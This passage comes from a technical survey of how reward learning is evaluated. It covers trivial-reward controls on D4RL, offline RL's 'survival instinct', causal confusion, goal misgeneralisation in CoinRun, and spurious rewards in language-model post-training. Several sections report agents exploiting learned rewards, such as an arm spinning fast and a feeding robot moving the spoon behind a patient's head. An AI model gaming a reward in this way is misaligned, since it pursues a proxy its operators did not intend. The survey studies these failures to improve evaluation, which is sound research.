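The simplest example is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm that copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than usual. The weight is e^((R − V)/β), where R is the return that followed the action, V is the estimated return from that state and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero, so every action has a weight of e⁰ = 1. As Shin and colleagues point out, this makes AWR identical to behavioural cloning.

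### Trivial rewards on D4RL

Shin and colleagues trained AWR on 17 D4RL datasets with the true rewards, with every reward set to the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. D4RL names its robot datasets after the policy that produced them, which is untrained for "random", partly trained for "medium" and fully trained for "expert". The table gives some of the scores, averaged over three runs.

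| Dataset | True | Average | Zero | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, medium size | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Half-Cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
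| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

The last column measures how much performance suffers without the true reward:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(\text{True} - \max(\text{Average}, \text{Zero}, \text{Random}),\, 0\big)}{\text{True} - \min(\text{Average}, \text{Zero}, \text{Random})} \times 100\%$$

For the maze, the ratio is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%. For the medium Half-Cheetah dataset, it is (4,096.0 − 3,984.4)/(4,096.0 + 285.8), or 2.5%. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% for the datasets in their main experiments.

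The scores in the "Random" column almost certainly come from a policy that acts at random, not from training on random rewards. They are identical across all five Half-Cheetah datasets and across all five Hopper datasets, whereas training results would vary with the data. Leaving them out of the formula raises the figure for the maze to 96.2% and the figure for medium Half-Cheetah to 56.4%. The Half-Cheetah figure is misleading because the agent lost less than 3% of its score. The percentage is large only because the denominator has shrunk to 197.7 points, the gap between the scores for the true reward and the worse of the two trivial rewards.

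A clearer measure would take the gap in score between agents trained on the true reward and agents trained on the better trivial reward, and divide it by the gap between the true-reward agents and the random policy. Medium Half-Cheetah would stay at 2.5%. The maze would be at 111%, because agents trained on either trivial reward did worse there than the random policy.

Episode endings also affect these results. When the constant reward is positive, AWR gives more weight to actions from longer recordings. Hopper's recordings end when the robot falls, and the average reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets and the true reward on four of them. Neither trivial reward was consistently better on Half-Cheetah, where all recordings have the same length.

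The zeros for expert data are weaker evidence than they seem. Even with the true reward, AWR scored only 468 on the expert Half-Cheetah data, compared with 4,096 on the medium data, so it evidently failed to use the expert data well with any reward.

### Training on the opposite of the goal

In a larger test, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They used three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives results for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The "medium-replay" data come from many stages of an agent's training, and the "medium-expert" data mix two levels of skill.

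| Dataset | Average in the data | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
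| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the expert datasets, every reward produced roughly expert performance, which is what we would expect if the agent copies the recorded behavior. Copying can't explain the result on the medium Hopper dataset, where the agent trained on zero rewards stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps and scored 94. The recorded robot fell after 457 steps on average, and the cloned policy after 541.

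On the random Hopper data, the zero-reward agent stayed up for 714 steps on average, although the recorded robot had lasted only 22. The agent's score of 22.6 corresponds to about 715 points, or about one point per step, which a robot can get by standing in place. In the recordings of a partly trained robot, the robot hops forward, so an agent that stays within those data does too.

### Why the agent can beat the recordings

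Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small gridworld in which touching a key earns 1 point and touching lava loses 1. The recordings show mediocre play. A recording ends early if the agent touches lava and runs until the time limit if the agent wanders. If the agent reaches the key, it is treated as staying there forever. The longest recordings are therefore the successful ones, which Li and colleagues call length bias.

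A simple pessimistic algorithm trained on these recordings learned the same policy from all three wrong rewards, and that policy reached the key. The algorithm penalises each action in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the action appears in the data, and it assigns the lowest value to whatever would follow a recording that stops early.

Behavioural cloning failed on the same data because it chooses actions by how often they appear in each state, so it also copies the steps that led some recordings into the lava. The pessimistic algorithm accounts for what follows each action. Each step towards the lava is in the data, but nothing after the lava is, so the algorithm gives the lava a low value, which spreads back to the steps that lead to it. Li and colleagues call this long-term tendency to stay within the data the "survival instinct".

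A pessimistic algorithm can learn to avoid failure even when the reward favours it. Suppose a robot earns −1 at every recorded step, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to anything outside the data, including whatever follows a fall. Staying upright forever gives a return of −100. Falling after 50 steps gives −39.5 for those steps plus 0.605 × (−200) = −121 for what follows, or −160.5 in total. The robot therefore stays up, although an ordinary CartPole agent trained on the same reward learns to drop its pole.

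A robot trained on wrong rewards can still learn to stay upright only if falling takes it outside the data. If a recording includes the fall as a proper ending, the robot can fall without leaving the data. Li and colleagues therefore removed the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker recordings before training on wrong rewards.

Removing the falls raised ATAC's score when trained on the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8 on the random Hopper data and from 84.8 to 88.1 on the medium data. Much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage on the random data therefore comes from removing the falls.

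The true reward also affected the results through tuning. For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that control pessimism and kept the one with the best true score, which requires knowing the true reward. They did not tune the decision transformer, one of the five algorithms, and it scored between 62 and 64 on the medium Hopper data with every reward, so tuning can't fully explain why wrong rewards worked.

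### Positive data bias

Whether the survival instinct helps depends on the data. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased towards a set of rewards if, for every reward in the set, any policy that nearly maximises that reward while staying within the data is also nearly optimal under the true reward. The bias is 1/ε, where ε is the largest loss of true return among such policies. It is infinite if an optimal policy generated the data, because any policy that stays within the data then acts optimally.

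Their main theorem states that a pessimistic algorithm then learns a good policy from any reward in the set. It needs these conditions:

- The rewards in the set lie between −1 and 1.
- The data have a positive bias towards the set.
- Some policy never leaves the data, and the data cover the best such policy for each reward in the set.
- An agent that leaves the data only slightly can gain only slightly more of the wrong reward.
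- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to do well even if rewards outside the data are very low.

The trained policy then falls short of the best true return by at most ε + O(ι), and its discounted chance of leaving the data is at most ι, which shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. The proof does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

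Li and colleagues also estimate the bias from experiments:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\big)}$$

Here J\* is the best possible true return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If J\* is 100, ATAC's scores give 11.8 (100/8.5) for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 (100/59) for the medium-expert Half-Cheetah data. The formula uses the worst of these scores, unlike the trivial-reward control, because it measures whether all the wrong rewards work.

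Recordings of goal-reaching tasks can have the same bias. For each of 15 Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a program that can do the task and 100 by the same program with added noise. They ended each attempt on success, which they treated as staying at the goal forever, while failures timed out after 500 steps. On inserting a peg with new goal positions, cloning succeeded 58% of the time and ATAC 82% with the true reward. ATAC succeeded 88% of the time with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated rewards. On opening a drawer, cloning succeeded 88% of the time, but ATAC succeeded only 72% of the time with the true reward and between 35% and 69% with wrong ones. Li and colleagues note that the original Meta-World doesn't end attempts on success, so its data generally lack this bias.

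### A flaw or a form of robustness

Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. This helps someone who needs a working policy. For example, an agent might learn to treat patients without recordings of patients coming to harm.

They also tested whether pessimism alone can keep an agent safe. They deleted every unsafe step from the recordings for 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, then trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did on 7. ATAC exceeded the limit by a wide margin on all four tasks that involved circling.

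The same robustness is a flaw in a benchmark for reward-learning methods, because an algorithm with a stronger survival instinct may score higher than one that learned a better reward.

In practical use, a method that tolerates a wrong reward may also fail to respond to a correct one. When ATAC was trained on the medium Hopper data with a negated reward, which favoured moving backwards and falling over, the robot still hopped forward almost as well as an expert. An operator who wanted the robot to go backwards would have had the same result. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a new reward can't easily correct social biases in recorded decisions.

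### When the reward matters again

The reward matters when the data contain several ways to keep an episode going and only some are what the user wants. Recordings in the medium-expert Half-Cheetah data all last 1,000 steps, but their scores range from 0 to nearly 100. Staying within the data isn't enough for the agent to learn which recordings to follow, and ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to 46.4 with zero rewards. The varied medium-replay Hopper data had a similar effect. More varied data can therefore improve the best achievable policy while making the agent more dependent on a good reward.

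Random data can test a reward only with an algorithm that can learn from them. On the random Half-Cheetah data, ATAC scored 2.2 with the true reward and with every wrong one. CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 30.7 with the true reward and no more than 1.0 with the wrong ones.

Shin and colleagues also built tasks in which the data favour no particular goal. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions in a version of CartPole that always lasts 200 steps, then used preferences to teach three behaviours. Agents taught to balance the pole kept it balanced and in view for 111 steps per episode, up from 23 in the data. Those taught to spin it clockwise did so for 128 steps, up from 71, and those taught to spin it anticlockwise did so for 190, up from 72. Shin and colleagues did not report a trivial-reward control for these tasks, but a zero reward would be the same for all three, so a policy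 trained on it couldn't do well at spinning the pole in both directions.

In another task, six volunteers taught an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete circuit. All six succeeded.

### Benchmarks built to need a reward

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* introduced datasets on which training with wrong rewards leads to worse performance. For most of its Meta-World data, the researchers trained ordinary agents on the true reward, stopped when the agents succeeded about half the time, and kept everything the agents had done. The researchers then trained on the data with zero, random and negated rewards to check that performance dropped.

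The paper's own method, LiRE, inserts each new clip into a ranked list by comparing it with clips in the list, so each label yields many preference pairs. The table compares LiRE with a standard reward model, using 500 comparisons for each. The first four columns are success rates in percent, and the shares come from the trivial-reward control.

| Task | True reward | Best trivial reward | Standard model | LiRE | Share, standard | Share, LiRE |
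|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 67.2 | −0.05 | 0.72 |
| Close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.5 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

On two of the tasks, the standard model, trained on 500 labels, did no better than a trivial reward, partly because its training was short. With 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300, its success rate on the button task rose to 33%, still well below LiRE's 77% with the same training. A method tested only on opening the drawer would have looked nearly perfect either way.

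*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses these datasets because agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL's locomotion tasks because of the survival instinct. It mainly uses recordings of agents that explored simulated robot tasks without task rewards, so the data aren't biased towards the behaviour being tested.

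*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) still uses D4RL. It tests its method on eight D4RL datasets, four of them for locomotion tasks, and reverses up to 40% of the preference labels to see whether the method tolerates labeling mistakes. If a negated reward works on a dataset, an agent could pass that test even with every label reversed. The paper also reports the correlation between the learned and true rewards across the recordings, which the survival instinct can't inflate.

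## Tests that never leave the training conditions

A learned reward can agree with the true one on every recording in a dataset and still be badly wrong about behaviour that nobody recorded. Whether a test shows this depends on where the agent goes. The expected return of a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, R(s)$$

where R(s) is the reward in state *s* and d_π(s) is the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits counting for less. Two rewards that agree in every state the policy visits therefore give it the same return, however much they differ elsewhere. If the learned reward is too low in an unvisited state, the agent keeps away, which costs nothing unless the state was worth visiting. If it is too high, the error does no harm until the agent gets there.

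Errors of this kind matter under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets later differ from those it met in training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives gridworld examples in which the agent starts on a different side, the obstacles begin to move, the rewards change or the agent's view shifts by one cell. In reward learning, the agent can also cause the shift, because maximising the learned reward may take it to states absent from the labelled clips.

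### Several rewards that fit the same labels

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. Suppose the learned reward adds *a* for choosing the larger box and *b* for choosing the red one. The Bradley–Terry prediction then depends only on *a* + *b*, so the labels can't determine how much of the reward comes from size and how much from colour. If the colours are swapped, the prediction depends on *a* − *b* instead.

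| Learned reward | Predicted preference for the large box, in training | The same, after swapping the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Size only (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Half size, half colour (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 88% | 50% |
| Colour only (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) | 88% | 12% |

Collecting more comparisons of the same two boxes would not help. Which of these rewards the network learns depends on which feature it learns more easily.

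Some ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best. Ambiguity is harmful when two rewards have the same best policy in training but different best policies elsewhere. A learner can end up with the wrong reward through causal confusion, which means relying on a feature that accompanies what the person wants but isn't the reason they want it. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl, and it may learn to look for the bowl. This doesn't affect its performance as long as the bowl stays next to the cup.

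*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) produced the same mistake in a text task. The task was to pick the odd one out from five foods, and the other four came from the same category, such as fruit, throughout training. On new categories, the reward model often did no better than guessing, probably because it had learned to prefer any food outside the training category.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

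Researchers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts preferences it hasn't seen. Tien, He and colleagues show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) that a model can pass this check and still train a bad policy. They made 324 recordings of a trained agent, varying how often it acted at random from 0% to 100% of the time, and labelled all 52,326 pairs of recordings without errors. They then fitted a reward model to the labels, froze it and trained a new agent on it. The table compares this agent with one trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

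| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a total of 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The agent had maximised the wrong reward, so poor optimisation can't explain these results.

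The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster rotation went with slightly higher true reward, so the learned reward gave rotation speed a small positive weight. The agent earned a large learned reward despite the small weight by spinning very fast.

The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward network learned to give more reward the further back the spoon was. This is correct only until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the recordings contained little behaviour past that point.

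Tien and colleagues then tested what made the problem worse. On the reaching task, true performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, and removing them all improved it greatly. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help on the feeding task, where the main error concerned a relevant input, the spoon's position. The problem there was the limited coverage of the recordings.

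Larger reward networks didn't reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the full dataset, and larger networks did worse on small datasets. In one comparison using EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the recordings (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states the trained agent visited (0.707 against 0.598).

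Labelling errors lowered the agents' performance even when accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Hiding information had the largest effect. When the feeding reward could no longer use information about where the food went, the agent's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping food on it. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time.

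The exception was Half-Cheetah, one of the standard testbeds. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward roughly matched the true one on which policy was better. Tien and colleagues attribute this to how simple the true reward is. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly as an input. A researcher who tested only on Half-Cheetah could easily have missed the problem.

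### Telling the learner why

Hwang and colleagues tested whether stated reasons can resolve the ambiguity. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. Each label comes with the reason "the cube is larger". Their method splits the network's description of a clip into a part related to the stated reason and a remainder, then requires the first part to account for the preference. The table gives the percentage of preferences each reward model predicted correctly on the task of picking up the larger cube.

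| Reward model | Object data, usual colours | Object data, swapped | Images, usual colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task | 98 | 54 | 83 | 17 |
| Standard, four tasks | 99 | 71 | 87 | 53 |
| With reasons, four tasks | 100 | 77 | 98 | 96 |

The model trained on images scored 17%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it was mostly following colour. But the effect of the swap varied between tasks. The standard model working from object data still scored 99% on pushing the larger cube after the swap.

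Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 helped the standard models only slightly. A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct. People's reasons may be vague or wrong, so reasons could help less in practice.

Other recent work tries to separate the person's reasons from features that happen to accompany them. *GIFT* (2026) adapts a robot's learned reward to new situations by relating it to the person's broader intent. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to make language reward models ignore features such as answer length.

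### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

Training can leave a policy's goal ambiguous even when the agent receives the true reward. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin. In the version that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, the agent starts at the far left of every level and the coin is at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour.

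Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested it with the coin placed at random. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

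The average score can hide this failure because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The first agent kept going right when it missed a coin.

Even "go right" was only one of several goals that fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall where the coin usually stood. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, even though the estimated value was lower on the other side.

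In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice can't clearly be called a mistake without knowing which one was intended.

A little variety in training can help a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was always placed within a region near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

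These agents trained on the true reward, so their failures are not evidence about the quality of a learned one. But because a policy can fail even with the true reward, failures in reward learning are harder to diagnose. If an agent trained on a learned reward runs past a moved coin, the fault may lie in the reward, the policy or both. To check, researchers can freeze the learned reward and train a new agent on it in levels with moved coins. If the new agent also ignores the coins, the reward is probably at fault.

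### Training a new agent from scratch

Training a new agent on a frozen reward can expose errors in that reward, even in the original environment. McKinney and colleagues call this new agent the relearner. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward the sampler, because it produces the clips for labelling. Researchers usually evaluate only the sampler.

In one Half-Cheetah experiment, rewards were fitted to 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The sampler, the agent that produced the clips, trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, depending on the run, with the number of comparisons held fixed. More training raised the sampler's true return but lowered that of the relearner, a new agent trained on the learned reward. The rewards that were worst for training a new agent would therefore have looked best by the usual score, the sampler's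 true return.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happens because a well-trained sampler spends most of its time running well. Labellers mostly compare good running with slightly better running, and see few clips of an agent going from bad to good. A new agent starts with random movements, for which the learned reward gives little reliable guidance. The sampler doesn't need that guidance because it learned the early stages from earlier versions of the reward.

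This may also explain why Tien and colleagues, whose recordings ranged from expert to random behaviour, got a fairly good reward on the same robot. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The mechanism is easier to see in a 20 by 20 gridworld, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampler usually stays there, so the labelled clips contain little information about the outside room, and the reward network sometimes gives an outside cell a very high value by accident. The sampler may never find that cell. McKinney and colleagues trained the relearner by computing a near-optimal policy for the whole grid, so the relearner will go to any cell with a high enough learned reward.

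With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helps because the networks rarely make the same accidental error. If their errors were independent, the average's typical error would be about 45% as large (1/√5). The samplers' scores hardly changed, so the usual test would have shown almost no benefit from the four extra networks.

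The effect did not appear in a smaller gridworld with a single goal, where relearners did slightly better than samplers and extra sampler training did not hurt the relearners. McKinney and colleagues also caution that the frozen Atari rewards of Ibarz and colleagues may have failed for a different reason.

### Tests that change the conditions

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces a testbed to show which changes a method can handle. A simulated robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace in eight tasks, such as lining the blocks up or sorting them by colour. All the demonstrations for a task start from the same arrangement, and each test changes one aspect of the scene. Episodes have a fixed length, so their endings don't reveal the goal. The table gives average scores for agents trained on ten demonstrations, where 0 is the score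 for doing nothing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Same arrangement | Positions shifted slightly | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In one task, the robot drove in a similar forward arc wherever it started, yet a test on the original arrangement alone would have suggested that both methods had learned much of what the demonstrator wanted. Training on all the tasks together did not help with new layouts and often made new colours harder to handle.

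Toyer and colleagues chose demonstrations from which a person could work out the goal, so ambiguous demonstrations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They point out that 14-month-old infants can imitate an action on an object even when its colour and shape change. However, the scores measure policies, so they don't show whether a new agent trained on GAIL's learned reward in the new layout would have done better.

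New situations don't always require new information about the goal. In ProcGoal, a task by Freire and colleagues, the agent starts at a random point on a large grid and has to reach a goal ten steps away. It observes its own coordinates and the goal's, so the same rule, to move towards the goal, works from every start. There are about 808,000 possible starting situations, and 500,000 steps of training cover at most about 2% of them. Behavioural cloning still matched the expert, and most other methods did reasonably well, though their results varied widely between runs.

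In InitShift, the learner starts in a part of the tree that the expert never enters, and there is no such rule to find. Algorithms that learned rewards for places instead of actions avoided copying the expert's action, which was now wrong, but they did only about as well as chance.

### New feedback during training

Preference learning solved InitShift because it could compare clips from the learner's own side of the tree. Defenders of reward learning can generalize this argument: if an agent finds a state where the learned reward is too high, the labeller will see clips of that state and correct the error. The best-known evidence is the Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues, which played endless rallies when it had only early labels. They explain that an agent meets different situations as it improves. In their full method, labelling slows during training but continues throughout. Ibarz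 and colleagues likewise found persistent exploitation of the learned reward in Atari only when they froze the feedback.

However, continuing feedback doesn't always work. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten new recordings from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the policy still performed badly, even though the reward predicted preferences accurately. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and a different schedule might have worked better.

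McKinney and colleagues also collected labels throughout training, and their learned rewards still failed when used to train new agents. New feedback corrects the errors the current policy encounters, mostly rewards that are too high. The agent avoids places where the reward is too low, so those errors can persist, as can errors in places it has no reason to visit.

The repair also needs someone there to make it. In a simulator, a labeller can watch the robot move the spoon behind the patient's head and mark the clip as worse. With a real patient, the robot would have to make the mistake before anyone could correct it. If labelling stops when the robot is deployed, a good score from training with continuous feedback is weak evidence about what the robot will do when conditions change.

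## Language tasks and the pretrained model

An agent learning CoinRun starts with random button presses and gets almost everything it knows from reinforcement learning. A language model has first been pretrained to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Before reinforcement learning begins, it can already write a polite reply and solve many maths problems some of the time. Reinforcement learning may therefore raise its scores by making behaviour it already has more likely, without teaching it anything about the goal.

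Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show how much reward learning depends on the starting model. They rewarded models only for writing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the quotation in about 3.5% of its answers before training. It made little progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. If training samples 16 answers at a time, a rate of 3.5% gives at least one rewarded answer in 43% of groups, compared with 8% of groups at a rate of 0.5%.

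Partial credit can remove this limit. Clay and colleagues found that rewarding answers more the fewer edits they needed to match the quotation could teach the behaviour to models that had almost never shown it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related limit for rewards that depend only on the final answer. In the worst case, training may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the starting model.

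### Properties that language tasks share and lack

Most language tasks are one step long and deterministic. In mathematics and programming, a computer can also check an answer by comparing it with a key or running tests. The test sets are fixed and often public, so the pretraining text may include their questions.

Language training also has a counterpart to the pessimism of offline algorithms. It usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, by maximising

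$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y)\Big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *c* sets how much the reward counts, and the last term measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref. If the reward is constant, the best policy is the starting model itself. A weak reward therefore does limited damage, and if the starting model is already good, so is the result.

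Language tasks mostly lack two of the earlier hints. The reward usually arrives once, after the whole answer, so there is no dense progress signal. The end of an answer is no evidence of whether the answer is right, and a constant reward doesn't favour long answers, because each answer earns it only once.

The clearest experiments on language models use tasks with checkable answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how this training replaces the learned reward with a program that checks each answer. The reward isn't inferred from human judgements, so these experiments can't show whether reward learning works. They are relevant here because some include a trivial-reward control.

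The control has to be random. The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards are equal, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing. Coin-flip rewards do change the model, so they are a more demanding control than equal rewards.

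### Training on coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text, with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, where it scored 49.4% before training with these rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
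| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Coin-flip rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, about three-quarters of the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Rewarding the most common answer, which needs no answer key, produced 27.1 points, or 93% of the full gain. Subtracting the coin-flip gain from both numbers, as the trivial-reward control does, lowers that share to (27.1 − 21.4)/(29.1 − 21.4), or 74%. The reward for wrong answers isn't trivial, since many of them were close to the right one and a model has to do much of the same work to reach them.

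The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models rarely improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions postdate the models' training text, correct rewards were clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

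*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares random rewards with rewards for being confident on a related Qwen model, and finds that the random rewards are not competitive. Like a random reward, a confidence reward doesn't use the right answers, so it could serve as an additional control for language models, as a curiosity reward does for games.

### A starting score that was too low

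Some of the gain may come from testing the untrained model under unfavourable conditions. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python." Measured from 64.4%, coin-flip training added only about 6 points. The same opening lowered one Llama model's score by 21.6 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same work, reports that a prompt irrelevant to mathematics raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4%, presumably meaning percentage points.

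*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question. The template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen models that had never trained on conversations. Much of the apparent learning was the model adapting to the template and returning to the score it could reach without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt.

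The Python opening works because of a habit from pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, which accounts for a little under half of the observed gain. Other habits must have changed too, and Shao and colleagues mention that the trained model repeated itself less.

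### Clipping in the training algorithm

A better prompt can show that the ability was already there, but it doesn't explain why coin flips would bring it out. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple theory of noisy rewards. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, and the errors are random, the useful part of the reward shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

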